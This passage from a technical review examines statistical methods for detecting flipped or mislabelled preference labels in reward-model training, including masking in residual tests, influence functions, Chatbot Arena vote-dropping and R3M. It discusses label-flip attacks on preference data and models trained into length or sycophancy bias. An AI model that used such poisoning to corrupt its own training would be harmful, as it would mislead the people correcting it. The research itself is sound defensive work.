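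On Croux and colleagues' clean samples, the weighted slopes had nearly twice the mean squared error of the ordinary ones. Weighting by distance also removes good leverage points, just as robust distances flagged cases 11–14 in the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data. Croux and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because a correctly labelled point far from the boundary has little influence on a logistic fit. But Valdora and Yohai warn that discarding good distant points can give more influence to bad points closer in.

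A more basic limitation is that distance doesn't depend on the preference label, since flipping the label turns $z$ into $-z$, which is equally far from zero. A screen based on distance can limit the damage from unusual pairs, but it can't identify which of them are mislabelled. Reward models also tend to normalise their internal features, so no pair can lie arbitrarily far out. The more likely problem is many wrong labels on ordinary pairs, which distance weights don't address.

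### Pairs with a true margin of 3

Randomly flipped labels flatten a logistic fit even when no example has extreme features. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves that, with a single feature and under mild conditions, contaminated labels always make standard logistic regression underestimate the slope.

Suppose every comparison in a large dataset has a true margin of 3, so annotators choose the better answer 95.3% of the time. Random errors then flip a share $\rho$ of the labels. By a standard formula, which *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses for classification, the share of labels favouring the better answer becomes

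$$\bar p = (1-2\rho)\,\sigma(3)+\rho$$

With 20% flips, $\bar p$ is 77.2%. A Bradley–Terry model fits this share exactly, which gives a margin of $\log(0.772/0.228)=1.22$ instead of 3.

The usual test for an outlier in logistic regression is the Pearson residual, the observed response minus its fitted probability, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. Analysts commonly flag a case if the residual exceeds 3 in absolute value. For a preference pair with margin $g$, it simplifies to

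$$\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{\sqrt{\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))}} = e^{-g/2}$$

The test therefore flags every pair with a margin below −2.2. In this dataset, a label that contradicts the fitted preference has a residual of 4.48 when no labels are flipped and 1.84 when 20% are.

| Labels flipped | Fitted margin | Residual of a contradicted label | Flips flagged | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 4.48 | none exist | 4.7% |
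| 5% | 2.28 | 3.13 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 1.83 | 2.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.84 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0.37 | 1.20 | 0% | 0% |

Masking begins at a flip rate of about 5.8%, and it hides all the wrong labels at once because the pairs are all alike. A residual can exceed 3 only while fewer than one label in ten contradicts the fit, which is the same limit, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, that applied to z-scores. Ordinary disagreement among annotators already accounts for 4.7 of those ten percentage points, so a small share of flipped labels is enough to reach the limit.

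The test isn't very good below that rate either. With no flips, it still flags 4.7% of the labels, all of them honest choices of the lower-scoring answer. With 5% of labels flipped, its precision is 51%. Deleting one label at a time wouldn't help at higher rates, since thousands of other flips would keep the margin small.

The fitted margin stays positive at every flip rate below 50%, so a model trained on this dataset with 40% flips would still pick the better answer every time. Its accuracy on clean labels would be 95.3%, the same as with no flips.

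### Deleting suspects as a group

If flips mask one another, the obvious remedy is to remove all the suspects before judging any of them. Prodhan and Imon (2008), in *Identification of Pattern-disrupting Outliers in Logistic Regression*, do this with a residual that Imon and Hadi developed. The analyst chooses a suspect group $D$, fits the model to the remaining cases, and then calculates a residual for every case, including the suspects:

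$$r_i^{(-D)} = \frac{y_i-\hat\pi_i^{(-D)}}{\sqrt{\hat v_i^{(-D)}\,\big(1\mp h_i^{(-D)}\big)}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label, coded 0 or 1, $\hat\pi_i^{(-D)}$ is the probability that it is 1, fitted without the suspects, $\hat v_i^{(-D)}=\hat\pi_i^{(-D)}(1-\hat\pi_i^{(-D)})$ is its variance, and $h_i^{(-D)}$ is a measure of leverage. The sign is minus for the cases used in the fit and plus for the suspects, whose predictions are less certain. A suspect with a residual within ±3 is reclassified as an ordinary case, so being in the suspect group does not by itself make a case an outlier.

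Prodhan and Imon tested the method on 55 prostate cancer patients, using blood levels of an enzyme to predict whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Patients with affected nodes generally had higher levels. The three outliers, two of them invented for the test, had the highest levels but unaffected nodes. They flattened the ordinary fit so much that the predicted probability of affected nodes rose only from about 34% at the lowest level to 48% at the highest. None of the three had a residual below −1. After group deletion, all three were far beyond the cut-off, and no other patient reached it.

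In the same paper's artificial datasets of 40 cases each, the ordinary residual easily detected a single outlier but missed all the outliers in a group of four.

| Data | Outliers | Ordinary Pearson residuals | After group deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patients | 3 | −0.91 to −0.97 | −12.9 to −28.2 |
| Artificial, one outlier | 1 | −15.9 | −585 |
| Artificial, four outliers | 4 | −1.4 to −1.8 | −413 to −4,116 |

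Choosing the suspects is the difficult part. Prodhan and Imon set limits using the median and the MAD of the single feature. They suspect any case above the upper limit that has the label typical of low values, and any case below the lower limit that has the label typical of high values. No such simple rule exists for many features. Nurunnabi and West (2012), in *Outlier Detection in Logistic Regression*, list graphs, robust fits such as least trimmed squares, and the usual diagnostics as ways to find the suspect group. For a reward model, graphs are impractical, robust fits by random subsets are infeasible, and the usual diagnostics are subject to masking.

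Group deletion has the practical advantage of requiring only one extra training run, however many suspects there are. A developer might use it to delete every label with a negative margin. This would fail badly on the margin-of-3 dataset, because the remaining labels would all agree.

### When trimming leaves no finite fit

Deleting every contradicted label from that dataset leaves pairs in which the better answer always wins. The fit then keeps improving as the margin grows from 3 to 10 to 100, and no finite margin is best. Statisticians call data like these separated, which means that some set of coefficients predicts every label correctly. Scaling up those coefficients always improves the fit.

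Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, showed that the usual form of trimming distorts logistic regression even when the data are clean. Maximum trimmed likelihood, the counterpart of least trimmed squares, keeps the $h$ cases whose labels are most probable under the fit. In linear regression this mostly discards outliers, but in logistic regression improbable labels are part of the evidence about the slope. In clean data with a margin of 3, 4.7% of annotators choose the other answer, and their labels keep the fitted margin from exceeding 3. Trimming removes labels only from this minority, so the fitted margin grows. Čížek proved that the true coefficients generally fail to satisfy the conditions for a best fit, whatever share of the data the analyst trims.

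Removing a few cases can be enough to separate the two labels. Christmann and Rousseeuw (1999), in *Measuring overlap in logistic regression*, developed an algorithm to find the smallest number of cases whose removal destroys the overlap between the labels. The number is 3 for the 39 observations of finger constriction and 5 for a dataset of 189 births. Deleting a few suspicious cases from either dataset could therefore leave logistic regression with no finite estimate. A large neural network may be able to separate its training data without any deletions, in which case enough training would give even the flipped labels positive margins.

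Čížek's remedy is to trim cases without looking at their labels. His symmetric version discards the cases with the most extreme fitted probabilities, where one of the two labels would be very improbable. The remaining cases include both labels that match the model's predictions and labels that contradict them. The resulting fit is stable but imprecise, so he also used it to calculate weights for a second, more precise fit.

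He compared the methods on simulated samples of 100 cases, 5% of them outliers with the less likely label. He shifted two features by 1.5 standard deviations each in the moderate outliers and by 5 each in the distant ones. The table shows the absolute bias of the coefficients.

| Method | No outliers | Moderate outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.10 | 0.76 | 1.40 |
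| Weights from MCD distances | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Symmetric trimming | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Weights from the trimmed fit | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Distance weights reduced the influence of distant outliers but not of moderate ones, which the MCD could not distinguish from ordinary cases. Outliers had little effect on symmetric trimming, but its mean squared error on clean data was almost four times that of maximum likelihood. The two-stage method performed well throughout. On preference data, symmetric trimming would discard the pairs with the largest margins in either direction, where a flip should be easiest to recognise. A search for wrong labels would have to restore those pairs after the fit and check their margins.

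Another approach is to change the model so that a finite fit always exists. *Robustness against separation and outliers in logistic regression* treats the observed label as closely related, but not identical, to an unobserved true label. Even if all the observed labels agree, the model then allows for one of them being wrong.

Ordinary trimming can still be useful for prediction, which depends more on the direction of the coefficients than on their size. In a test in *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), an adversary flipped 1% of the training labels, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression on new data from 99.1% to 89.3%. A trimmed fit that kept 95% of the labels raised it back to 98.4%. The trimmed fit gave every flipped label a weight of zero, but it discarded 5% of the labels to remove 1%, so its precision as a detector was at most about 20%.

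### Reward models trained on swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that human annotators seldom notice when someone swaps their choices, then tested how swapped labels affect real reward models. Wu randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion, were each trained for one pass through the data. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

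The average margin on the test set fell steadily as the share of swapped labels increased. According to a curve fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3% swapped for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%, and it reached chance only at 50%, where it was down 17.4 points.

The DeBERTa result is close to what logistic regression predicts. In the margin-of-3 example, the margin halves at 14.9% flips. Smaller true margins take more flips to halve, but never more than 25% if the model has fully converged and its probabilities match the labels. Gemma's 32.6% exceeds that limit, so the theory doesn't describe the larger model well. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more corruption, but the Gemma figure comes from only three training runs per setting and varied by about 3 points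 between them.

An earlier experiment suggests that size does not always help. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained four models on each. With 30% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, a model with 1 billion parameters kept 90.1% of its best accuracy, while one with 7 billion kept only 78.9%. Even 78.9% is a weak result, because Wu's DeBERTa had a clean accuracy of about 67% on this dataset, and random guessing would keep about 75% of that.

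Shen and colleagues found that accuracy generally held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. As in the margin-of-3 example, the fitted probabilities moved towards 0.5 instead of reversing. Calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and its actual success rate, even improved. On one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30% added flips, so a developer who checked calibration would have judged the corrupted model to be better.

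Newer models show similar resistance to wrong labels on benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on graded preferences. With 25% of the labels corrupted at random, the model scored 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on RM-Bench, two tests of reward models. These scores were close to those without added noise.

Stable accuracy can hide a good deal of change, though. With 10% of the labels swapped, Wu's DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The models also came to rely more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30%. At 50%, the labels contained no information, but the models still tended to rank longer answers higher.

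### Easy pairs, hard pairs and the choice of answers

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping them on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swaps and 40% after the small-margin swaps, almost as high as the 44% that resulted from swapping half of all labels at random.

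This is surprising, because in Croux and colleagues' analysis the worst errors are those that contradict the fit most strongly. Wu's explanation is that near-ties contribute most to what a reward model learns. That is true of correct labels, which pull less on the model as their margins grow. But swapping the labels of an easy pair makes its margin strongly negative, so that pair should pull harder than a swapped near-tie. If the finding holds, the most harmful errors are also the hardest to find, but it comes from a single dataset and is worth repeating on others before relying on it.

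Wu tested whether flatter reward models lead to worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A separate language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. When that model also made the selection, the score improved by 0.335 over a random choice. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% it was effectively zero.

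This was not visible in the corrupted models' own scores. The score of the selected answer rose with N for every model, including the one trained on 50% swaps, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8 even if the scores are unrelated to quality. The experiment probably overstates the clean model's advantage somewhat, since that model was also the judge. It also did not include training a language model on the corrupted rewards.

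### Tests that need something clean

Wu found two tests that detect the corruption. The first trains five models on the suspect labels and five on clean ones, then checks whether their predictions differ by more than chance. It uses a method from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which compares two sets of preferences with essentially no assumptions about their distribution. This test detected the swaps at every level, including 10%.

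The second test, McNemar's, needs only one clean model and one suspect model. It counts the test pairs that only the clean model gets right and those that only the suspect model gets right, then checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. With 10% of labels swapped, the counts would be about 520 and 445 of the 8,552 pairs. The test detected corruption in 64% of comparisons at that level and in all of them at 20% and above.

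Both tests show that a dataset is corrupted, but not which labels are wrong. They also require a model trained on labels known to be clean, and anyone with enough of those would have less need for the suspect ones. Even the clean reference in Wu's experiment was only relatively clean, since Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the original HH-RLHF labels were wrong before any were swapped.

A reward model can be flat because some labels are wrong or because the true preferences are weak. Labels with a true margin of 3 and 20% random flips have exactly the same distribution as clean labels with a true margin of 1.22, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better fit would separate the two cases. Telling them apart takes outside information, such as repeated labels on the same pair, a trusted subset, or knowledge of how clear the preferences ought to be.

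## Finding the few comparisons that change a result

The diagnostics above look for labels that disagree with the fit. Another approach measures how much a result would change if certain comparisons were removed. The result might be a coefficient, a model's place on a leaderboard, or a reward model's error on trusted data. Deleting the right group all at once would avoid masking, but there are too many groups to try. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* estimates that testing every group of 16 people in a trial of 16,500, at one second per group, would take more than $10^{46}$ years. Analysts therefore rely on approximations, which masking can also affect.

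### Estimating the effect of one deletion

Give every comparison a weight of 1, and treat deletion as lowering that weight to 0. The influence function measures how fast the fitted model changes when the weight of one comparison starts to move. Extending that rate in a straight line to a weight of 0 gives an estimate of the effect of deletion without refitting anything. For a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features, deleting pair $i$ changes the coefficients by approximately

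$$\hat\beta_{(i)}-\hat\beta \;\approx\; -\,C^{-1}\,\sigma(-g_i)\,z_i, \qquad C=\sum_j \sigma(g_j)\,\sigma(-g_j)\,z_jz_j^\top$$

As before, $g_i$ is the margin of the pair and $z_i$ is the difference between the features of its two answers. The product $\sigma(-g_i)\,z_i$ is the pair's pull on the fit. The matrix $C$ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the coefficients in place. A comparison is influential if it pulls hard in a direction where few other comparisons resist. (The same tool can show how far a loss function lets extreme labels pull, which is how the designers of Hölder-DPO use it.)

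The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

### Two losses in 22 comparisons

Suppose answer A beats answer B 20 times and loses twice, and both losses are wrong labels. The fitted log-odds in favour of A are $\ln(20/2) = 2.30$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.909. Each loss contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.909 against A, and the curvature is $22 \times 0.909 \times 0.091 = 1.82$. Removing one loss is therefore estimated to raise the log-odds by $0.909/1.82 = 0.5$.

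| Removed | Remaining record | Fitted log-odds | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One win | 19–2 | 2.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| One loss | 20–1 | 3.00 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| Both losses | 20–0 | no finite value | unlimited | +1.00 |

The estimate is accurate for removing a win, because 19 others remain. It is too low for removing a loss, and it fails completely for removing both losses together. Each loss hides half of the other's estimated influence, because removing one roughly halves the curvature, to 0.95, and recomputing the estimate for the other then gives 1.0 instead of 0.5.

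The same failure occurs for any record. The estimate for removing a single loss is always 1 divided by the number of losses, so the estimates for all the losses add up to 1. But removing all of them leaves the data separated, with no finite fit. The one-step Newton approximation is more careful because it also subtracts the curvature of the deleted comparisons. It gives 0.52 for removing one loss and 1.10 for removing both, which is still finite.

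The two losses would have the same influence whether they were honest or mistaken. At log-odds of 2.30, honest annotators would choose B one time in eleven, so the fitted model predicts two losses in 22 comparisons.

### Additive and greedy searches

The most influential set of size $k$ is the $k$ observations whose removal changes a chosen quantity the most in a chosen direction. In the example, removing the two losses raises A's log-odds more than removing any other pair, and removing any two wins lowers them the most.

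An additive search calculates the effect of each observation separately and selects the $k$ observations with the largest effects. A greedy search removes the observation with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects and repeats. It resembles backward selection, but it ranks observations by their effect on the result instead of their studentized residuals. Either search can use influence functions or the exact effect of each single deletion.

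*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* tested all four combinations on ordinary linear regressions. Deleting less than 1% of the points was enough to reverse the sign of a slope in every dataset except the simulated cluster, where it took about 1%.

| Data | Points to delete | Additive, influence | Additive, exact | Greedy, influence | Greedy, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points and one outlier | 1 | missed | found | missed | found |
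| 1,000 points and a distant cluster | 10 | missed | missed | found | found |
| Activity of two genes, 65,539 points | 172 | missed | missed | found | found |
| House prices and pool size, 340 points | 3 | missed | missed | found | found |

In the first dataset, the ordinary points have a slope of −1, and a single outlier at $x = y = 10^6$ changes the fitted slope to almost +1. The influence function for a slope is the residual multiplied by a term related to leverage. The outlier pulls the line almost exactly through itself, so its residual is close to zero, and the leverage term also shrinks as the outlier moves away. Its estimated influence is therefore smaller than an ordinary point's. The greedy search also fails, because it makes only one deletion and chooses it with the same estimate.

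Additive searches, which sum the effects of single deletions, can miss clusters of outliers even when each of those effects is exact. If one outlier is deleted, the others still hold the fitted line in place, as happened with the Hawkins–Bradu–Kass data. The paper proves that for two outliers far out in nearly the same place, the sum of their separate effects approaches zero, while their joint effect generally doesn't. A greedy search can still find such a cluster, because each deletion weakens it and makes the remaining outliers easier to detect.

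Swamping also affects influence measures. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a measure based on leaving out one case at a time flagged nearly all the good points.

The exact greedy search failed only on datasets built to defeat it. It is also practical for linear regression, taking 76 seconds on 75,000 rows with 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for the additive influence method. But it refits the model after every deletion, so finding 1,000 labels this way for a reward model would take about 1,000 training runs.

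### An exact formula for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a way to avoid both the approximation and the greedy search for a single least-squares coefficient. Let $x_i$ be the feature of interest, after adjustment for any other features, and $r_i$ the residual. Deleting a set $S$ changes the coefficient by exactly

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

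The numerator is the combined pull of the deleted points, and the denominator is the curvature that remains without them. To see why adding up single effects can be misleading, suppose the ordinary points have a slope of −1 and their squared features add up to 100, and two outliers both lie at $x = 20$, $y = 20$. The fitted slope is 0.78, and each outlier contributes 89 to the numerator.

| Outliers deleted | Numerator | Remaining curvature | Actual fall in slope | Influence estimate |
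|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89 | 500 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Both | 178 | 100 | 1.78 | 0.20 |

Deleting the second outlier doubles the numerator and divides the denominator by five, so the effect is ten times as large. The influence function keeps the denominator at its original value of 900.

Konrad and Kuschnig define two ways observations can interact. A set has joint influence if deleting it has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. An observation is masked if it belongs to the most influential set of size $k$ but is not among the $k$ observations with the largest individual effects. The two losses in the 20-to-2 record have joint influence, but neither is masked, because they have the two largest individual effects. Masking in this sense concerns a point's effect on a result, so a masked point can still have a large residual.

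Masking can make a greedy search miss the most influential set of points. In one example with five points, point A has the largest individual effect, but the most influential set of three doesn't include it. A greedy search removes A first and can't put it back, so it never finds that set.

Their algorithm finds the best set of a given size by guessing the largest possible effect, $\eta$, and improving the guess:

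1. Give every observation the score $x_i r_i + \eta x_i^2$, which rewards both its pull and the curvature that its removal would take away.
2. Select the $k$ observations with the highest scores.
3. Calculate the exact effect of deleting them, and use it as the new $\eta$.
4. Stop when the selected set no longer changes.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this algorithm always finds a most influential set. On problems small enough to check every possible set, it matched the exhaustive search in every one of more than 10,000 trials per design, while the greedy search sometimes returned a worse set. The algorithm took less than 200 milliseconds to find a set of 100,000 observations among a million.

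They also applied it to seven trials of microcredit, small loans to people with little access to banks. Removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated benefit in two trials, and removing 15 was enough to reverse it in all seven. In the trial from Mongolia, the greedy search made an early choice that it could not undo, so its estimate of the largest possible decrease stayed too small. Elsewhere it usually came close to the largest effect but often chose different observations. That is acceptable for measuring how fragile a result is, but less so for finding wrong labels, which requires identifying the right observations.

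The method doesn't carry over directly to preference models. In least squares, the curvature depends only on the features, so subtracting the deleted points' contribution is easy. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the curvature also depends on the fitted margins, which change after every deletion.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Bradley–Terry models also rank language models on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, and the fitted scores determine the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to drop to change the model in first place.

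They started with the closest rivals and used influence functions to find the votes that contributed most to the gap between their scores. They then dropped those votes and refitted the model to confirm that the ranking changed. Because the search is additive, masking could hide a smaller set that would also change the ranking, so the counts below are upper limits.

| Dataset | Judge | Votes dropped | Share of votes |
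|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Deleting carefully chosen votes is far more damaging than deleting random ones. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset in the table, the top model stayed the same in all 100.

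Much of the rankings' fragility comes from near-ties at the top. After Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap, and changing the top group in that ranking took 29 votes. They suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its rankings may have fewer near-ties.

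The two votes on Chatbot Arena look like mistakes. In each, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model, though GPT-5.1 judged its answer to be clearly better. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas for a CV. Dropping the two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview above GPT-4-1106-preview. But the fit uses only the names of the models and the outcome of each vote, so every loss by the same model to the same opponent has the same influence, whether or not the voter was right.

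Other influential votes were unremarkable. Dropping one vote swapped Gemini Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, the models in tenth and eleventh place. Gemini Pro had won that vote, as expected from its higher rank. The vote was influential only because the two models' scores were almost equal, so a search for labels that contradict the fit would not have flagged it.

### Looking for flipped labels with trusted data

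Using influence to find wrong labels requires a measure that wrong labels make worse. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the error on a small set of trusted comparisons. A training label is suspect if giving it more weight would increase that error.

They took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to imitate two biases. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer, and in the other, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flatters or agrees with the user. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and scored every training label. They chose trusted comparisons that opposed each bias, using 2,629 in which the better answer was shorter for the length bias and 171 in which it was less sycophantic for the sycophancy bias.

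The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Other scoring methods, including one based on the reward model's confidence in the chosen answer, and therefore on the margin, reached about 0.6. At the same false positive rate, influence functions also found 5.3 percentage points more of the flips for length, and 14.8 more for sycophancy, than GPT-4o did when it was asked to pick the better answer.

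Even with an AUC of 0.80, many flagged labels are clean when flips are rare. If the scores of flipped and clean labels were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of the length flips would mean flagging about 36% of the clean labels, for a precision of only 13%.

Precision was higher at the very top of the list. Min and colleagues also scored the original labels, with no added flips, and had people check the 100 that the length test ranked as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. The share of errors was more than three times as high among the top-ranked labels as in the random sample, but over a third of the top-ranked labels were correct. A correct label can easily score badly on this test, because a label that rightly prefers a long answer may still pull the model away from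 a trusted set in which short answers always win.

The method's performance depends heavily on the choice of trusted data. With comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length fell to 0.620. A trusted set that mixed short and long preferred answers also did worse than the targeted one, so the method works best when the analyst already suspects a particular bias. A trusted set of just 50 comparisons was enough to detect the biases.

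Better detection doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and scored those comparisons using 100 trusted ones. Deleting the 10% scored as most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They did not check how many of the deleted labels were wrong.

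Without trusted data, an analyst can still rank labels by how much they affect the result, but this helps little in finding careless errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* ranked comparisons by the impact of flipping their labels. After one attack, the top 30% contained 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped labels, or 42%. Random flips were not concentrated there, so checking the highest-impact labels first would have found no more of them than checking labels at random.

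## A reliability weight for each comparison: R3M and RW-DPO

Influence functions score labels after training, and they work best when the analyst has some trusted comparisons. Another approach gives each comparison its own parameter and estimates these parameters together with the model. She and Owen's mean shift does this for regression. R3M, from 2024, adds a similar shift to the margin of each preference pair. RW-DPO, from October 2026, gives each pair a weight that can weaken or reverse its label.

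Tibshirani (2013) had already applied the shift to binary labels in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*. She wanted an alternative to filters that judge labels with a classifier trained on those same labels, because such filters suffer from masking and swamping. One of her tests used 62 samples of tumour and normal colon tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes each. Biological evidence suggests that nine samples have the wrong label. Her method gave a nonzero shift to seven samples, all among those nine.

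### R3M: a shift for each margin

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a shift $\delta_i$ to the margin $g_i$ of each pair, so the probability of the observed choice becomes $\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big], \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

over both the reward model and the shifts. A positive shift can account for a surprising label without any change to the model's scores. The $L_1$ penalty puts a price on each shift, so most of them stay at zero.

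The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and set each shift to $\delta_i=\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-g_i,\;0\}$.
2. Hold the shifts fixed and take a gradient step on the reward model, using the shifted margins.

The first step is a single formula, so R3M takes hardly more computation than ordinary training. It also works for DPO, with the DPO margin in place of $g_i$.

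R3M shifts only pairs with a margin below $\log(1/\lambda-1)$. The shift raises the margin to that threshold, where the pair's pull on the fit is $\lambda$. R3M therefore caps the pull of surprising labels without removing it, as soft thresholding does in regression. This protection is modest because a label's pull in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit is already at most 1.

The value of $\lambda$ also determines which pairs get a shift. At 0.5, every pair that the model ranks opposite to its label gets one. At 0.75, only pairs with margins below −1.1 do. At 0.1, the threshold is +2.2, so many pairs get a shift even though the model ranks them as labeled, and a nonzero shift is only weak evidence that the label is wrong.

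In the dataset where every pair has a true margin of 3, an ordinary fit gives a margin of 1.22 when 20% of the labels are flipped. R3M with $\lambda=0.85$ gives the same fit and flags nothing, so the flips are still masked. With $\lambda=0.5$, it flags every label that contradicts the fit, which are 95.3% of the flips and 4.7% of the clean labels, and the margin rises to 1.75. Without any flips, $\lambda=0.5$ gives a margin of 3.67, which is too high because R3M also discounts honest choices of the lower-scoring answer. In this dataset, R3M flags labels that contradict the fit only when they make up less than a share $1-\lambda$ of the data.

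### What R3M's guarantee covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for the case of finitely many prompts and answers. If $s$ of the $n$ labels are corrupt and there are $k$ combinations of prompt and answer, then with high probability

$$\lVert\hat R-R^*\rVert^2_{\Sigma}+\frac1n\lVert\hat\delta-\delta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0k}{n}\right)$$

The first term on the left is the error in the rewards, weighted by how often each answer appears in the comparisons. The second is the average squared error in the shifts. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the limits on the size of the rewards and shifts.

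With more data, $C_0k/n$ shrinks to zero, but $4s/n$ does so only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, if a dataset grew from 10,000 labels to a million while the wrong ones rose from 100 to 1,000, the contamination rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate of 20%, $4s/n$ stays at 0.8 however many labels they provide. A constant rate is more realistic, since collecting more labels doesn't make annotators more careful.

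The theorem shows that the harm from wrong labels approaches zero as their share of the data does. Bukharin and colleagues describe it as showing that R3M can learn the true reward and identify the outliers, but the claim about identifying outliers doesn't follow. The theorem uses a penalty of $1/n$ in an objective that averages the loss over the $n$ pairs but not the penalty. This corresponds to $\lambda=1$ in the update formula above, at which every shift is zero and R3M reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

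### R3M on robots and language models

Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots to move, using preference labels they generated from a known reward. They corrupted the labels in three ways: by adding random errors that were more likely on close calls, by giving more weight to the end of each clip, and by flipping the clearest comparisons. R3M gave better results than the standard loss in 26 of 27 settings.

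Flipping the clearest comparisons was very damaging. With a quarter of the labels flipped this way, robots trained with the standard loss achieved 8 to 21% of the return they could reach with the true reward. R3M raised this to only 16 to 26%.

Bukharin and colleagues then applied the DPO version of R3M to Llama-2 7B, without adding errors to the data. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the trained models' answers against those of the model before preference training. The win rate on dialogues from HH-RLHF was 64.1% with R3M and 59.9% with ordinary DPO, and on summaries it was 62.1% with R3M and 57.7% with DPO. A simpler method, which trained one DPO model, deleted the pairs with low margins and trained again, did slightly better than R3M on summaries (62.6%) but worse than ordinary DPO on dialogues (55.1%).

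R3M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summaries have noisier labels. But these shares also depend on $\lambda$, which they chose from values that put the threshold between −0.6 and −1.7. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong, far more than 1.2%, so R3M probably missed most of the errors. Claude 3 agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest, so they were at least more suspect than average.

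### RW-DPO: from trusted to reversed

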